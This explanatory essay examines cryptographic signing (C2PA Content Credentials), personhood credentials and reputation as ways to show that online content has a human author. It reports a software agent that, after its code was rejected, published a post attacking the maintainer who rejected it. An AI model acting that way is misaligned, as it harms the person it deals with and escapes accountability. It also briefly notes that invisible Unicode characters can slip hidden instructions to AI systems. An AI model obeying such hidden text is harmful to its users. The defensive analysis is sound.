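# Reputation and Cryptography as Ways to Show That Online Content Has a Human Author

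## What it means to say that content has a human author

For most of the web's history, readers assumed that a person had written what they read there. Language models now produce reviews, essays and comments that readers cannot reliably tell from human work, and other models do the same for photographs and voices. By mid-2025, roughly 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted, according to figures collected in *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026). Engineers, platforms and scholars have proposed two broad remedies. One is to attach a cryptographic code, which anyone can check, to the content or to the account that posts it. The other is to rely on reputation, the record that a source has built up and would damage by deceiving. Both are supposed to help readers find a human author, meaning a person who composed the content rather than someone who only posted, signed or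 approved it.

Someone deciding where to eat might read a restaurant review posted online under the pseudonym Quince. This reader wants to know that a person wrote the review, but does not need to know Quince's real name.

### Signatures, certificates and records

Suppose Quince signs the review. Quince's software first runs the text through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. Moving one comma gives a quite different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same one. The software also holds a key pair, two long numbers that it generated together. Quince keeps one secret and publishes the other. If m is the review and H the hash function, the signature is

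s = Sign(secret key, H(m))

The reader's software hashes the copy it received and checks the signature s against that hash and the public key. The check succeeds only if someone signed exactly that text with the matching secret key.

A public key is just a number, so the reader needs some reason to connect it with anybody. A certificate provides that reason. It is an issuer's signed statement that the key belongs to a named device, program, organisation or person. Anyone could issue certificates, so checking software carries a trust list of the issuers whose certificates it accepts. The ACLU of Florida, a civil-liberties group, gives the example of a bystander who films a police officer using force. The camera signs the video with a secret key that the manufacturer put in its chips. The bystander then cuts a part that would identify them, and the editing program signs a record of the cut.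 A viewer can check both signatures with the manufacturers' public keys.

All this depends on the people who maintain the trust list. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out that an attacker cannot technically forge the signer, but can sign with a certificate that appears to come from someone else. This deception works until someone detects it.

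Readers can judge a source by its reputation without any mathematics. The reader opens Quince's profile, finds six years of reviews, and remembers agreeing with three of them. In TechRadar's *AI Slop won in 2025*, Lance Ulanoff describes judging the bird photographer Carl Bovis in much the same way. After following Bovis for years and seeing hundreds of his pictures, Ulanoff trusts that the pictures Bovis posts were taken with a camera. A reputation system is any arrangement that records a source's past conduct and lets others use that record to decide whether to trust the source. The standard weakness of such systems is the Sybil attack, in which one actor runs many false identities to gain influence meant for many people. For example, a restaurant owner with forty accounts can use them to praise the restaurant and one another.

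### Six claims in one sentence

"A person wrote this review" runs together several claims, and they need different evidence.

1. Integrity: the file is unchanged since someone signed it.
2. Release: a given key or account released it.
3. Control: a person controls that key or account.
4. Distinctness: that person is not also behind many others.
5. Composition: that person composed the words.
6. Answerability: someone answers for them.

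Integrity is easy to achieve without release. Suppose a stranger copies Quince's review, swaps in the name of another restaurant, makes a new key pair and signs the result. The signature is valid because the text hasn't changed since the stranger signed it, but Quince never released that text. Among the known attacks on signed media, Young and colleagues list a version of this in which the attacker removes the original record, alters the content and signs it again.

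An account can also publish a text while no person is controlling it. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, DiResta describes MJ Rathbun, a software agent that offered code to the charting library matplotlib. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent looked up his personal website and published a post calling him weak and insecure. The post did come from Rathbun's account, and somebody had started the agent, but according to DiResta the attack on Shambaugh came from the software.

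The restaurant owner's reviewers meet the condition of control but not distinctness, because one person controls Quince and the thirty-nine others. Multiple accounts are fairly common. Porcelli cites Meta's estimate that duplicates make up roughly a tenth of its monthly active users and false accounts about 4%.

For the review, the most important gap is between distinctness and composition. Quince may be one honest customer with one account who ate the lamb, asked a chatbot for 600 words about it and pasted in the result. This would be relayed content, which is machine-made content that a real person or genuine device passes on under a valid signature or account. Checking the key, the account or the number of accounts will not expose it. Porcelli, whose scheme would open websites only to visitors for whom a person vouches, acknowledges that a machine may have written a page that a person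 vouches for. In *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, a survey of regulation, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) similarly note that provenance tools, which record where a file came from and how it changed, verify the file's source and integrity but not whether a human made it without AI.

Finally, Quince may have composed every word, but from a throwaway address and about a dinner that never took place. If the restaurant complains, there is nobody to answer for the text. Conversely, a critic who prints a chatbot's draft under their own byline answers for it without having composed it. *The question of AI authorship* (2026), an essay in literary theory, emphasises this responsibility, arguing that whoever lends their name to a text takes ownership of its content and purpose, and accountability for them. Some readers will be satisfied with that. DiResta worries about "attribution collapse", in which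 nobody can tell whether an agent is impersonating a person, acting on a person's behalf or substituting its own judgement, and so nobody can be held responsible. Rathbun's operator, for example, stayed hidden and never had to take responsibility.

None of the six claims amounts to truth. Quince can be a unique, accountable human author and still be wrong about the lamb.

Composition is also the claim with the least settled meaning. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) counts a text as human-authored if any human composed it by typing, pausing and revising. That is weaker than the claim in the list, since Quince could have hired a copywriter. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) instead separates ideas (what the author decided to say) from prose (the words), either of which can come from a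 person or a model. For example, the ideas could be Quince's and the prose a chatbot's.

Convention determines how much machine help turns human prose into AI prose. The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, including the lightest edits in one dataset, which changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, labels a text AI-assisted only if the editing exceeds a certain threshold. Under the benchmarks' stricter rule, Quince's prose could count as AI prose even if a chatbot only fixed the commas. Most diners would presumably mind that much less than an invented paragraph about the smell of the kitchen.

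### The older signs of a person

Readers and sites seldom had direct evidence of any of this, so they took things that were hard or expensive to automate as signs of a person. A coherent 600-word review of a dinner used to take someone an hour to write, and few people would spend that long on a restaurant they had never visited unless someone paid them. Sites also counted each network address as one user, asked for phone numbers, which are harder to get than email addresses, and set CAPTCHAs, tasks that people could do more easily than machines. DiResta traces CAPTCHAs from distorted text to the "I'm not a robot" checkbox, which scored mouse movements in the background, and then to invisible systems that grade a visitor's behaviour.

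People could bypass CAPTCHAs long before machines could interpret images. By 2010, Porcelli notes, a market was reselling human labour to solve the puzzles for as little as one dollar per thousand. A correct answer showed that a person had been involved somewhere, possibly working for somebody else's program. Programs can now solve the puzzles themselves, and one passes every challenge in the reCAPTCHA v2 system with no more attempts than a person needs. Tests that require a realistic interface and a plausible trace of actions still stop some agents, but an adaptive solver recovers within months of each new defence. The other signals were no more reliable. Virtual numbers made it possible to get around phone checks, and a network address identifies a device or a network, which many people may share. Automated traffic made up more than 53% of all web traffic in 2025.

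Fluent prose was the last sign of human authorship to fail. Porcelli cites one experiment in which 4,600 participants could not detect self-presentations written by a language model, and another, a three-party Turing test, in which judges took a model with a humanlike persona for the human 73% of the time. Readers were never very good at identifying human writing. *The question of AI authorship* cites a 2017 study by Hopkins and Kiela in which half of the evaluators failed to recognise texts by Dickinson, Dryden, Tennyson and Shakespeare as human work.

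### Why finding machines is a different task

AI detectors and watermarks are designed to reveal machine origin, so a reader who wants to know whether content has a human author has to infer it from the lack of a positive result. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) distinguishes detection, which concerns whether someone may have used AI, from authentication, which concerns whether provenance data can pass a check.

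When a detector does not flag an ordinary text, that is now strong evidence that a person wrote it. Desai and colleagues tested general-purpose models as detectors on 36,427 documents, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-made ones while wrongly flagging only one of 9,687 English texts written by people. On a site where half the reviews came from machines and nobody disguised them, only about 3% of the reviews that passed would be machine-made. The evidence is weaker when someone means to deceive, because they can check their drafts with a detector, for under three cents a document with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and post only one that passes. Mixed work is also harder to judge. Where a model had written up or polished a person's ideas, the best detector in a smaller sample judged the prose correctly 81% of the time. *Humanly* (2026), which proposes logging the writing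 process instead, objects that a detector examines only the finished text, so it cannot distinguish a human draft with AI polish from an AI draft with human edits.

Detectors also make mistakes with images and video. *Dream machine* (2026) recounts how, in early 2026, YouTube's detection system labelled a claymation short AI-generated, though an animator known as Tiny Grandma had made it by hand, frame by frame. Young and colleagues guess that good proprietary detectors reach about 95% accuracy on images and videos from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They add that people trust a detector more as it improves, so its misses do more harm.

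A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator puts into its output. Unless it was forged, a watermark is good evidence that a machine produced the content. Text with no detectable watermark may have a human author, but it may also be machine-generated text that was paraphrased, is too short for reliable detection, or came from an open-source model whose user never added a watermark.

### Three positions

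If catching machines will not do, something has to vouch for people, and proposals differ over what.

Camera makers such as Leica, Sony and Nikon favor signing content where it is made, as do Microsoft and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the standards body Microsoft co-founded. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* presents this approach as a shift from detecting deepfakes after the fact to proving where content came from. Of the six claims, signing at the source supports integrity and release.

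DiResta would rather establish that an account belongs to a person. In 2024, DiResta and a group of security researchers, cryptographers and policy specialists proposed personhood credentials, which show that the holder is a real person without revealing which person. Each issuer gives a person only one credential. Porcelli also favors this approach, as does the company World, which scans irises. They aim to establish control and distinctness. DiResta thinks signing content does not address this aim, because when bots flood a public comment site, the problem is not that the comments lack watermarks.

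The remaining view is that readers should look to who is speaking and what that source has done before. Platforms have worked this way for decades, as Reddit does with its karma scores, and Ulanoff trusts Bovis in the same way without software. A record bears most directly on answerability, because a source can lose the reputation it has built. None of the three approaches gives direct proof of composition, which is what the reader of the review asked about.

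People combine these views. Around New Year 2026, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, published a post predicting that platforms would get worse at identifying AI content as AI got better at imitating reality. Engadget's *Instagram chief* quotes his conclusion that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media". He suggested that camera manufacturers could cryptographically sign images at capture. He was describing a signature, although engineers usually use "fingerprint" to mean a hash that matches similar copies of a file. He also called labelling only part of the solution. BetaNews' *Adam Mosseri suggests highlighting ‘real media’ rather than AI content* prints extracts in which he says he wants platforms to show where an account is, when it was created and what else it has posted, so that people can decide whom to trust.

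Engadget's writer complained that this left the hard part to the camera companies, with few details of how it would work. om.co's *Who decides what's real in the age of AI?* (2026) objected to the other half, ranking sources by credibility, arguing that a platform that does this has made itself the judge of what is real. Mosseri called that argument an overstatement.

A plainer difficulty with Quince's review is that no camera was involved. According to Young and colleagues, signed provenance records under the coalition's standard work for text only in limited settings, such as Office documents and PDF files, and a text box on a review site is neither. Ulanoff liked Mosseri's plan but admitted in the TechRadar column to being unsure how anyone might fingerprint human writing.

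## The case for signing content where it is made

Suppose Quince adds a photograph of the lamb to the review. Because the picture comes from a camera, the phone can sign it where it is made, as Microsoft, Adobe, Google and the camera makers recommend. They argue that it is better to certify what is real, since nobody will catch every fake.

### Why certify real media

Young and colleagues make the fullest version of this case. They describe detection as a continuing race between generators and detectors, and they cite tests in which off-the-shelf detectors of AI images fell below 70% precision on hard examples. In other tests they cite, some detectors caught under 30% of deepfakes when deliberately attacked.

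Signing avoids this race because checking a signature involves no judgement about whether a picture looks real. Even a perfect generator won't help a forger who lacks the secret key. The forger has to steal a key or get a device that holds one to sign fake content. Signing also relies on people who have a reason to do it, such as photographers who want to be believed, whereas labelling fakes requires the cooperation of whoever runs the generator.

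Signing can also defend a genuine picture that somebody wants to discredit. If Quince photographs a hair in the lamb, the restaurant can claim that a machine made the picture. A detector can only estimate whether that is true, and attackers can manipulate it. Young and colleagues conclude that a signature on the original is the only trustworthy protection against claims that real media is fake. They also expect synthetic media to outnumber authentic media eventually, and most files to mix the two. A label reading "contains AI" would then apply to nearly everything and readers would learn very little from it, so they call for "certifying reality itself" instead.

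The obvious risk is to honest people whose pictures carry no signature. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that signing is optional and that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the provenance record, so a missing record is no evidence either way. Young and colleagues think that as signatures spread, people may still grow more sceptical of anything without one, including footage of atrocities that a witness shot on an ordinary phone. They propose education and wider access to signing devices. California has legislated for wider access by requiring makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders produced for sale there from January 2028 to let users attach provenance data.

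### From the shutter to the reader

These companies share the Content Credentials standard, often called C2PA after the coalition that maintains it. It attaches a signed provenance record, called a manifest, to each file. The coalition released the first version of the specification in December 2021 and version 2.3 in December 2025.

When Quince presses the shutter, the phone's camera program first writes a set of assertions, which are labelled statements about the file. They might give the camera model, the location and the fact that the picture is newly created, and include a small thumbnail. One assertion ties the manifest to the picture by means of a hash. The manifest will sit inside the file, and a file can't contain its own hash, because inserting the hash would change the file. The program therefore skips a stretch of bytes, the exclusion range, and records where it starts and how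 long it is. If F is the file and E the exclusion range, the program computes

h = H(F without E)

It then draws up the claim, C, which lists the assertions A₁, A₂ and so on with a hash of each, and signs it:

C = [H(A₁), H(A₂), …, H(Aₙ)]

s = Sign(secret key, H(C))

The assertions, the claim and the signature form the manifest, which the program writes into the JPEG. If someone alters a pixel, the picture no longer matches h. If they change the camera model in an assertion, that assertion no longer matches the claim. If they then update the claim to match, the signature check fails. The specification also separates assertions the signer makes from those it gathered elsewhere, so a manifest can carry information that the signer does not vouch for.

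The issuer of the phone's certificate has to be on a trust list. C2PA has kept a default list since version 2.0, released in January 2024, and designed it for certificates issued to hardware and software. In the same version, C2PA stopped counting humans and organisations as "actors" and deleted the field that identified the humans behind an assertion. Quince's photograph therefore carries the signature of a phone or its camera program. A separate specification, *Identity Assertion* (2024), lets people add proof that they control a digital identity and state what part they played in making the file.

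Products reach the trust list through the C2PA conformance programme, which the coalition launched in 2025. The programme certifies programs that write manifests, programs that check them, and certificate issuers. Since version 2.3, certificates can show how well the signing device protects its keys and software, so checking software can treat a weakly protected camera differently from a well-protected one.

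Suppose Quince now crops the picture and brightens it. The editing program checks the phone's manifest and keeps it as an "ingredient". It then writes and signs a second manifest that records both changes and contains a hash of the new file. Each later edit adds another manifest. An editor may remove an earlier assertion, such as the location, but has to declare the removal and can't substitute a different location.

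A chain of manifests gives weaker evidence about the original than about the final file. The reader's software can verify the phone's signature, but it can't hash the phone's original picture, because it has only the cropped one. The reader therefore has to trust that the editing program recorded the changes correctly. A thumbnail of the original helps, and Young and colleagues recommend that checking tools show it alongside the changed regions, since a trivial AI retouch could otherwise get a genuine photograph dismissed as AI-made.

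The reader's software looks for a manifest, verifies the signature, checks that the signer is on the trust list, and compares the hash in the manifest with a fresh hash of the file. If the manifest is missing, a watermark in the picture may contain a reference number that leads to a stored copy. Young and colleagues examined 60 possible combinations of results from checking a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. Only 20 justified high confidence, and all of them fell into two situations: a valid manifest was attached to the file, or a watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched exactly. A slightly compressed copy of Quince's picture would fail the second test, even though a person would see no difference.

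Passing the check doesn't make the assertions true, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out. C2PA's own principles rule out judging whether provenance data are good or bad, so the reader still has to decide how far to trust the signer.

### Moving the signature closer to the lens

How much a signer can be trusted depends heavily on who controls the signing machine. Young and colleagues consider data centres the safest place to sign, because the administrators want the signing service to work honestly and many layers of security protect the keys. On a personal computer, the owner is the administrator and can modify any program, including the one that writes manifests. Hardware can stop the owner from copying the secret key, but it does much less to stop an unauthorised program from using it.

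Real photographs are harder to sign securely than AI output. An AI company can sign its output in a secure data centre, but a real photograph begins on a device held by the person who might want to deceive. Young and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot support high-confidence results. They call for secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip that run code and hold keys out of reach of the rest of the device. Phones are better suited to this than computers because both Android and iOS can detect whether the owner has broken the system's protections and can report cryptographically that the signing program is running unmodified.

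*Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes putting that report in the manifest. An ordinary manifest may record only that "Device X" made a picture. Under the proposal, the device would add proof that certified firmware signed the picture inside an enclave, and a description of how secure the path from capture to signature was. Someone checking the picture could then verify the process without having to assume that the device's software is trustworthy.

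Manufacturers have begun to build signing into cameras and phones. Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with Content Credentials in October 2023. Google's Pixel 10 phones attach them to every JPEG that the camera app takes, according to Security Affairs' *Google Pixel 10 adds C2PA to camera and Photos*, and Google Photos adds them after edits, whether or not the edit used AI. The phone keeps its signing keys in tamper-resistant storage and uses each one only once so that nobody can link two pictures through them. The Pixel 10 reached Assurance Level 2, the highest the conformance programme had defined. Google cautions that the security of any claim still depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and that both need current security patches.

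On 9 September 2026, Apple announced Apple Reference Image for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, which owners have to turn on by choosing a Reference mode. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) describes a new sensor in the phone's Main camera that signs its data at the level of individual pixels at the moment of capture. On the Pixel, an app attaches credentials later, to a JPEG.

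Software has to turn the sensor's readings into colours and brightness before anyone can view them as a picture, and the result will no longer match the data that the sensor signed. Apple does this step on its own servers, in Private Cloud Compute, its system for remotely processing data from its devices. The phone sends the signed data there to be developed into an image that Apple describes as unalterable. This fits Young and colleagues' reasoning about data centres, since the phone's owner doesn't control the machine that produces the reference picture. But the viewer has to trust Apple's servers as well as its sensor, and the photographer has to send Apple the data.

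Quince can still crop and brighten the ordinary photograph. The reference image appears beside it in the Photos app, so a viewer can compare the two instead of reading a log of edits. Apple (2026) says the image confirms "what the sensor saw at the moment of capture". That wording is careful, because someone can also photograph a picture on a screen. Besides signatures, Apple plans to support SynthID, a watermarking standard that helps identify pictures that AI made or edited.

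### Sound and text

Young and colleagues regard fake audio as especially hard to detect because languages, accents, ages, recording quality and compression vary so much. That makes the case for signing stronger for sound than for pictures. As with pictures, a reporter's recorder could sign an interview, an editing program could add a note that it shortened the file, and a listener could check both. C2PA added support for AIFF audio files in April 2023. Version 2.3 added Ogg Vorbis audio and new ways to describe edits to sound, and extended signing to live video streams. A signed recording shows that a given device produced the file, but not whether a person or a loudspeaker was in front of the microphone.

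Text does not come from a sensor. In January 2026, Young and colleagues described limits on signing it, but their account was already slightly out of date. Version 2.3 of the specification, dated December 2025, included a method for plain text, the kind Quince types into a review box.

The method hides the manifest among the characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number, includes 256 invisible characters known as variation selectors. Normally a selector follows a visible character and specifies a particular form of it, such as an emoji in colour. A byte also has 256 possible values, so a program can convert each byte of a manifest into one selector and add the whole run to the end of the review. Quince's readers see nothing unusual. Someone who copies and pastes the entire text also copies the manifest, but someone who copies only the first paragraph does not.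 To check the manifest, software removes the invisible run, puts the remaining characters into a standard form and hashes them.

The hidden manifest can be longer than the visible text. One example in the specification sets aside 4,213 bytes for a manifest. At one selector per byte, that manifest would add more characters than Quince's 600-word review contains.

Peter Constable and Joshua Hadley, who work on Unicode, raised the scheme with the committee that maintains the standard. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (2026), they argue that it uses valid characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules, but concede that it is unlikely to disrupt searching or the display of text. According to the Unicode Consortium, the committee discussed the scheme's fragility and security in January 2026 and recommended a formal liaison with C2PA. Two months later, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in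 *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, proposed a stricter rule for Unicode 18.0. Software would display misplaced selectors as missing characters, because attackers can use invisible ones to hide information from users or slip instructions to an AI system. Programs that followed this rule would display thousands of missing-character boxes at the end of Quince's signed review.

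C2PA seems to regard the hidden run of characters as a last resort. According to *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for a program that implements this method, the specification reserves it for cases where no other way of embedding a manifest is feasible. Version 2.4 of the specification, from April 2026, covers two other methods. In source code or a structured document, a visible block in a comment can hold the manifest or a link to it. On a web page, either can go in the page's header, where readers don't see it. Encypher, a company that helped write the text rules and sells signing services, covers all three methods in its *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*.

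A review site could therefore sign its pages without invisible characters, but the site would then be the signer. Its signature would show that the site published these words under Quince's name. A reader who visits the site over a secure connection already has good reason to believe that, so the signature would help when someone copied the page elsewhere.

The push to sign text also has little to do with human authors. Constable and Hadley suspect that it is urgent partly because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic text in a machine-readable form. A company that has to label a chatbot's output has a legal reason to adopt manifests for text. Quince has no comparable reason, and a review site gains little by asking for a manifest.

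### The flaws and the repairs

The most thorough criticism of Content Credentials so far is *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the US National Security Agency and the firm Hacker Factor. It examines version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of checking programs and an early version of the conformance programme. It also contains the first formal-methods analysis of the core protocols, which models the exchanges mathematically and looks for every way that an attacker's interference could leave the signer and the checker with different beliefs.

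They say C2PA has two security goals: a checker should detect tampering with the manifest and changes to the protected parts of the file. They add three goals they consider essential: the signer and the checker should agree on the timestamp, two approved checkers should agree with each other, and a checker should detect a change anywhere in the file. They found that C2PA achieves none of the five.

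The most serious problem is that tools for checking signatures can fail to tell users that a certificate has been revoked. Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the image's signature as valid. Another approved checker, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither told the user that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

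C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. The only method it permits queries an online service about a certificate when someone checks a file, which could reveal what people are looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that software could download a list of all revoked certificates and check it privately, but the specification forbids such lists. Their proposal is better because it protects the reader's privacy and still detects the revoked camera. Young and colleagues also call for regular updates to the lists of trusted signers after incidents of this kind.

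Revocation can hurt honest photographers too, because their pictures may depend on the same certificate as the fake. The specification addresses this with a trusted timestamp, a statement by an independent service that a signature already existed at a certain time. If the timestamp shows that a camera signed a picture before the revocation, software can keep accepting the picture. However, the formal analysis showed that someone can replace the timestamp without detection, because the timestamp covers the signature but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp. The researchers propose including timestamped evidence among the signed assertions. Version 2.2 has a field for the signing time, but this is only the signer's claim.

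Timestamps are also optional, and signatures can become invalid as they age. C2PA's introductory example describes a camera's manifest as valid indefinitely. Yet an image from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the signature check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep certain election records for 22 months.

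The exclusion range creates a different gap. A device may leave ordinary metadata out of the hash along with the manifest, so that a user can later delete a location without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro did this with GPS coordinates. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the coordinates in one of its pictures, and an approved checker displayed the false location without a warning. C2PA's rules restrict the range to manifests and metadata, so the pixels stay protected, but viewers can hardly be expected to know which details on their screen the signature covers. The problem would be serious for Quince's photograph, because the location is what connects the lamb to this restaurant. The researchers suggest handling deletions with additional signatures, which would allow the hash to cover the entire file.

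Checkers also contradicted each other about whether a signature was valid and whether AI had made an image. One cause was that manifests did not have to state which version of the specification they followed. Since version 2.3 they can include this, but it is optional. Golaszewski and colleagues found little help in the conformance programme, which relied largely on companies' own reports and did not examine source code or test how products behaved. Young and colleagues are much more positive and describe the programme's public list as a foundation for high-confidence checks. That description is premature, because the programme certified both of the tools that disagreed about the Nikon image.

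The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 have since included some of the researchers' suggestions, but the researchers report that version 2.4 addresses none of their remaining concerns. They advise against relying on Content Credentials yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence, but call the idea promising and its underlying cryptography "battle tested".

Nearly all of these faults concern what the signature covers and what checking software does with it. Nobody broke a hash function or forged a signature without a key, and stricter rules could fix most of the problems without new mathematics. The flaw Horshack found is harder to fix with rules alone. The Nikon camera used a genuine key to sign a picture that its sensor had not captured from life. Better revocation would limit the damage afterwards, but preventing such signatures requires a device that can't be made to sign the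 wrong thing. Even Google's assurances apply only if the phone is intact and up to date.

The two groups also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Young and colleagues are most confident in media that a secure data centre both generates and signs, and they warn that manifests from ordinary devices may contain inaccurate assertions. Golaszewski and colleagues tested the system that people have now. On both accounts, a valid signature from a camera is useful evidence, but a reader with much at stake should also ask which device made it and whether the checker looked for a revoked certificate.

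### What a valid signature proves about the review

If Quince's photograph passes the check, the reader learns that the file, apart from any excluded metadata, has not changed since a recognised phone signed it. If the phone is secure, the reader also learns that the picture came through its camera. This establishes integrity and release, but not who held the phone or whether they ate the lamb.

A valid signature on the text gives the reader less, because it shows only that a particular writing program or website signed those words. It would be just as valid if someone had relayed them from a chatbot. An identity assertion could add that the holder of a certain digital identity claims to be the author. That would give the reader someone to hold responsible, but the claim of authorship would still be Quince's own.

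The signed photograph may therefore make the review more credible than a signature on the review itself would. It is some evidence that a person with a phone sat in front of a plate of lamb, which a chatbot could not have done. It does not show who wrote the review.

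## The case for proving that an account belongs to a person

The restaurant owner with forty accounts can get past a check for signed photographs without forging anything. They photograph forty plates of their own lamb with a genuine phone and post each picture under a different name, and every signature is valid. If the phone is a Pixel 10, which uses a new key for each picture, nobody can tell from the signatures that one phone took them all.

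Advocates of personhood credentials want the review site to check the people behind the accounts instead. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) is the founding statement of this view. DiResta helped to write the proposal, with co-authors from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities.

### Counting people

They first argue that fake personas used to need people to run them, often low-paid workers who each managed many accounts, which limited how many personas there were and how convincing they could be. AI makes fake personas both cheaper and more lifelike. Even crude automation had done damage before that. In 2017, bots sent the US Federal Communications Commission nearly 18 million comments while it was deciding whether to repeal its net neutrality rules.

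Labels on content miss much of this activity. Adler and colleagues describe a large group of AI-run accounts that only repost things real people wrote. There are no machine-made posts for a detector to find, and any provenance record may be accurate, but the accounts still mislead readers about how many people support the message.

Reviews, petitions and public consultations all assume that participants are separate people, so they stop working once one person can run a thousand convincing agents. DiResta calls this failure "Sybil collapse". The restaurant chain Cracker Barrel cancelled a new logo after an online backlash, and one analysis attributed 44.5% of the posts in the first 24 hours to automation. DiResta grants that real people disliked the logo too, but the bots changed how many people appeared to dislike it.

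The remedy relies on two assumptions that Adler and colleagues made about AI in 2024: that it could not pass as a person offline and that it could not break modern cryptography. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, their co-author Tobin South illustrates the first by saying that AIs can't turn up at the DMV, the office where Americans get driving licences. DiResta mentions a service called RentAHuman through which agents give people tasks in the physical world, so an agent can now hire somebody to go there. But the hired person can still enrol only once with each issuer, so getting a thousand credentials from one issuer takes a thousand people. The second assumption holds only while nobody, human or machine, has an efficient way to solve the mathematical problems on which the cryptography depends.

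### From enrolment to a refused account

The system has to limit each person to one credential per issuer and give the holder a separate pseudonym on each site. Neither the sites nor the issuer can link these pseudonyms, even if they pool their records. The two requirements are hard to combine because the obvious way to enforce a limit is to recognise people. Cryptographers have worked on credentials that hide their holder since the 1980s, and several designs meet both requirements. The design described here is a common type, and World ID uses a version of it.

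Quince begins by enrolling with an issuer. The issuer might examine a passport, scan Quince's irises or ask Quince to appear in person, and it has to check that it hasn't enrolled Quince before. Quince's phone then generates a long random secret, k, which it keeps. It sends the issuer only a hash of the secret,

e = H(k)

and the issuer adds e to its list of enrolled people.

When Quince joins a review site, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here, the statement is that the phone knows a secret whose hash is on the issuer's list. The site can check the proof against the list without learning which entry is Quince's. If the phone signed something instead, as the camera did, the site would need a public key to check the signature, and if Quince used the same key everywhere, any two sites could compare keys and discover that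 they shared a user.

It may seem impossible to prove that you know a secret without giving any of it away. A simpler proof, devised by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, shows how it can work. Suppose the public entry is e = gᵏ, where g is a fixed number and the arithmetic wraps round at very large numbers, as hours do on a clock, so that nobody can practically work back from e to k. The phone picks a random number r and sends t = gʳ. The site replies with a random number c. The phone answers with

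z = r + ck

and the site checks that

gᶻ = t × eᶜ

An honest answer passes because gʳ⁺ᶜᵏ equals gʳ multiplied by (gᵏ)ᶜ. Someone who doesn't know k can prepare an answer for one value of c, but can't predict which value the site will choose. The site learns nothing about k because the random r masks it. The site could have produced equally convincing numbers alone, by choosing c and z first and calculating a t to fit. A personhood credential needs a more elaborate proof that covers the whole list at once, but it also proves knowledge of a secret without revealing it.

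This is not yet enough to stop the restaurant owner. A proof that hides which entry it concerns also hides the fact that someone has used that entry forty times. So the phone sends a second item, the nullifier:

n = F(k, service name)

F, a function much like a hash, always gives the same code for the same inputs, and codes for different services look unrelated to anyone without k. The zero-knowledge proof also covers n, so the phone can't send a made-up code.

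Suppose Quince's code for the review site is 7f3a (a real one would be far longer). The site stores it with the new account. Quince then uses the same credential to join a chess forum. The service name is different, so the code is too, say c19e, and the two sites can't tell from these codes that they share a member. A month later Quince tries to open a second account at the review site. The phone can make a fresh proof, but the inputs to F haven't changed, so the code is 7f3a again. The site finds that code in its records and refuses to open the account.

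The issuer can't track Quince across sites either. It knows that e belongs to Quince, but it can't recover k from e, and without k it can't calculate 7f3a. The phone has to generate the secret k itself, because an issuer that supplied it could calculate Quince's code for every site. The phone must also check that the service name belongs to the site asking for the proof. Otherwise the chess forum could request a proof under the review site's name and learn 7f3a. The protection covers only the credential. As Adler and colleagues point out, sites can still track people by other means, such as their browsers' characteristics.

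The same code helps a site enforce a ban. If the site suspends Quince for abuse, it can refuse any later account that presents 7f3a, without knowing Quince's name. Adler and colleagues suggest that a site might allow each person three accounts instead of one, with no way for anyone to connect them. A designer could do this by including a number from one to three among the inputs of F.

The limit applies to each issuer separately, and Adler and colleagues want there to be several issuers, since a single one would have great power over its holders. A person can therefore hold several credentials. If a site accepts m issuers and allows a accounts for each credential, one person can open at most

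m × a

accounts. With five issuers and one account per credential, the restaurant owner's forty accounts become five. Adler and colleagues accept this looser limit as the price of giving people a choice.

Lost phones are a harder problem for this design. If the issuer replaces Quince's credential with one based on a new secret, all of Quince's codes change, and Quince can join every site again. Adler and colleagues want credentials to expire or holders to prove themselves again periodically, which limits how long a stolen credential stays useful. But each renewal also changes the holder's codes unless the holder keeps the old secret.

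### What the issuer can know

The cryptography protects the issuer's list of people but doesn't check that the list is accurate. If an issuer enrols one person twice, or enrols people who don't exist, the resulting proofs will still pass. DiResta reports leaked audio from 2025 in which the founder of Humanity Protocol, a private issuer, admitted that its network had issued roughly nine million "Human IDs" but had verified only about one million of them as human.

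Many issuers start from state documents. A passport is evidence that its holder once went through a government's in-person checks, so an online issuer can rely on those checks without meeting the holder. Adler and colleagues suggest that a state could offer one credential to each person with a tax number. The holder shows the document once and can then prove individual facts, such as being over 18, without giving a name or birth date.

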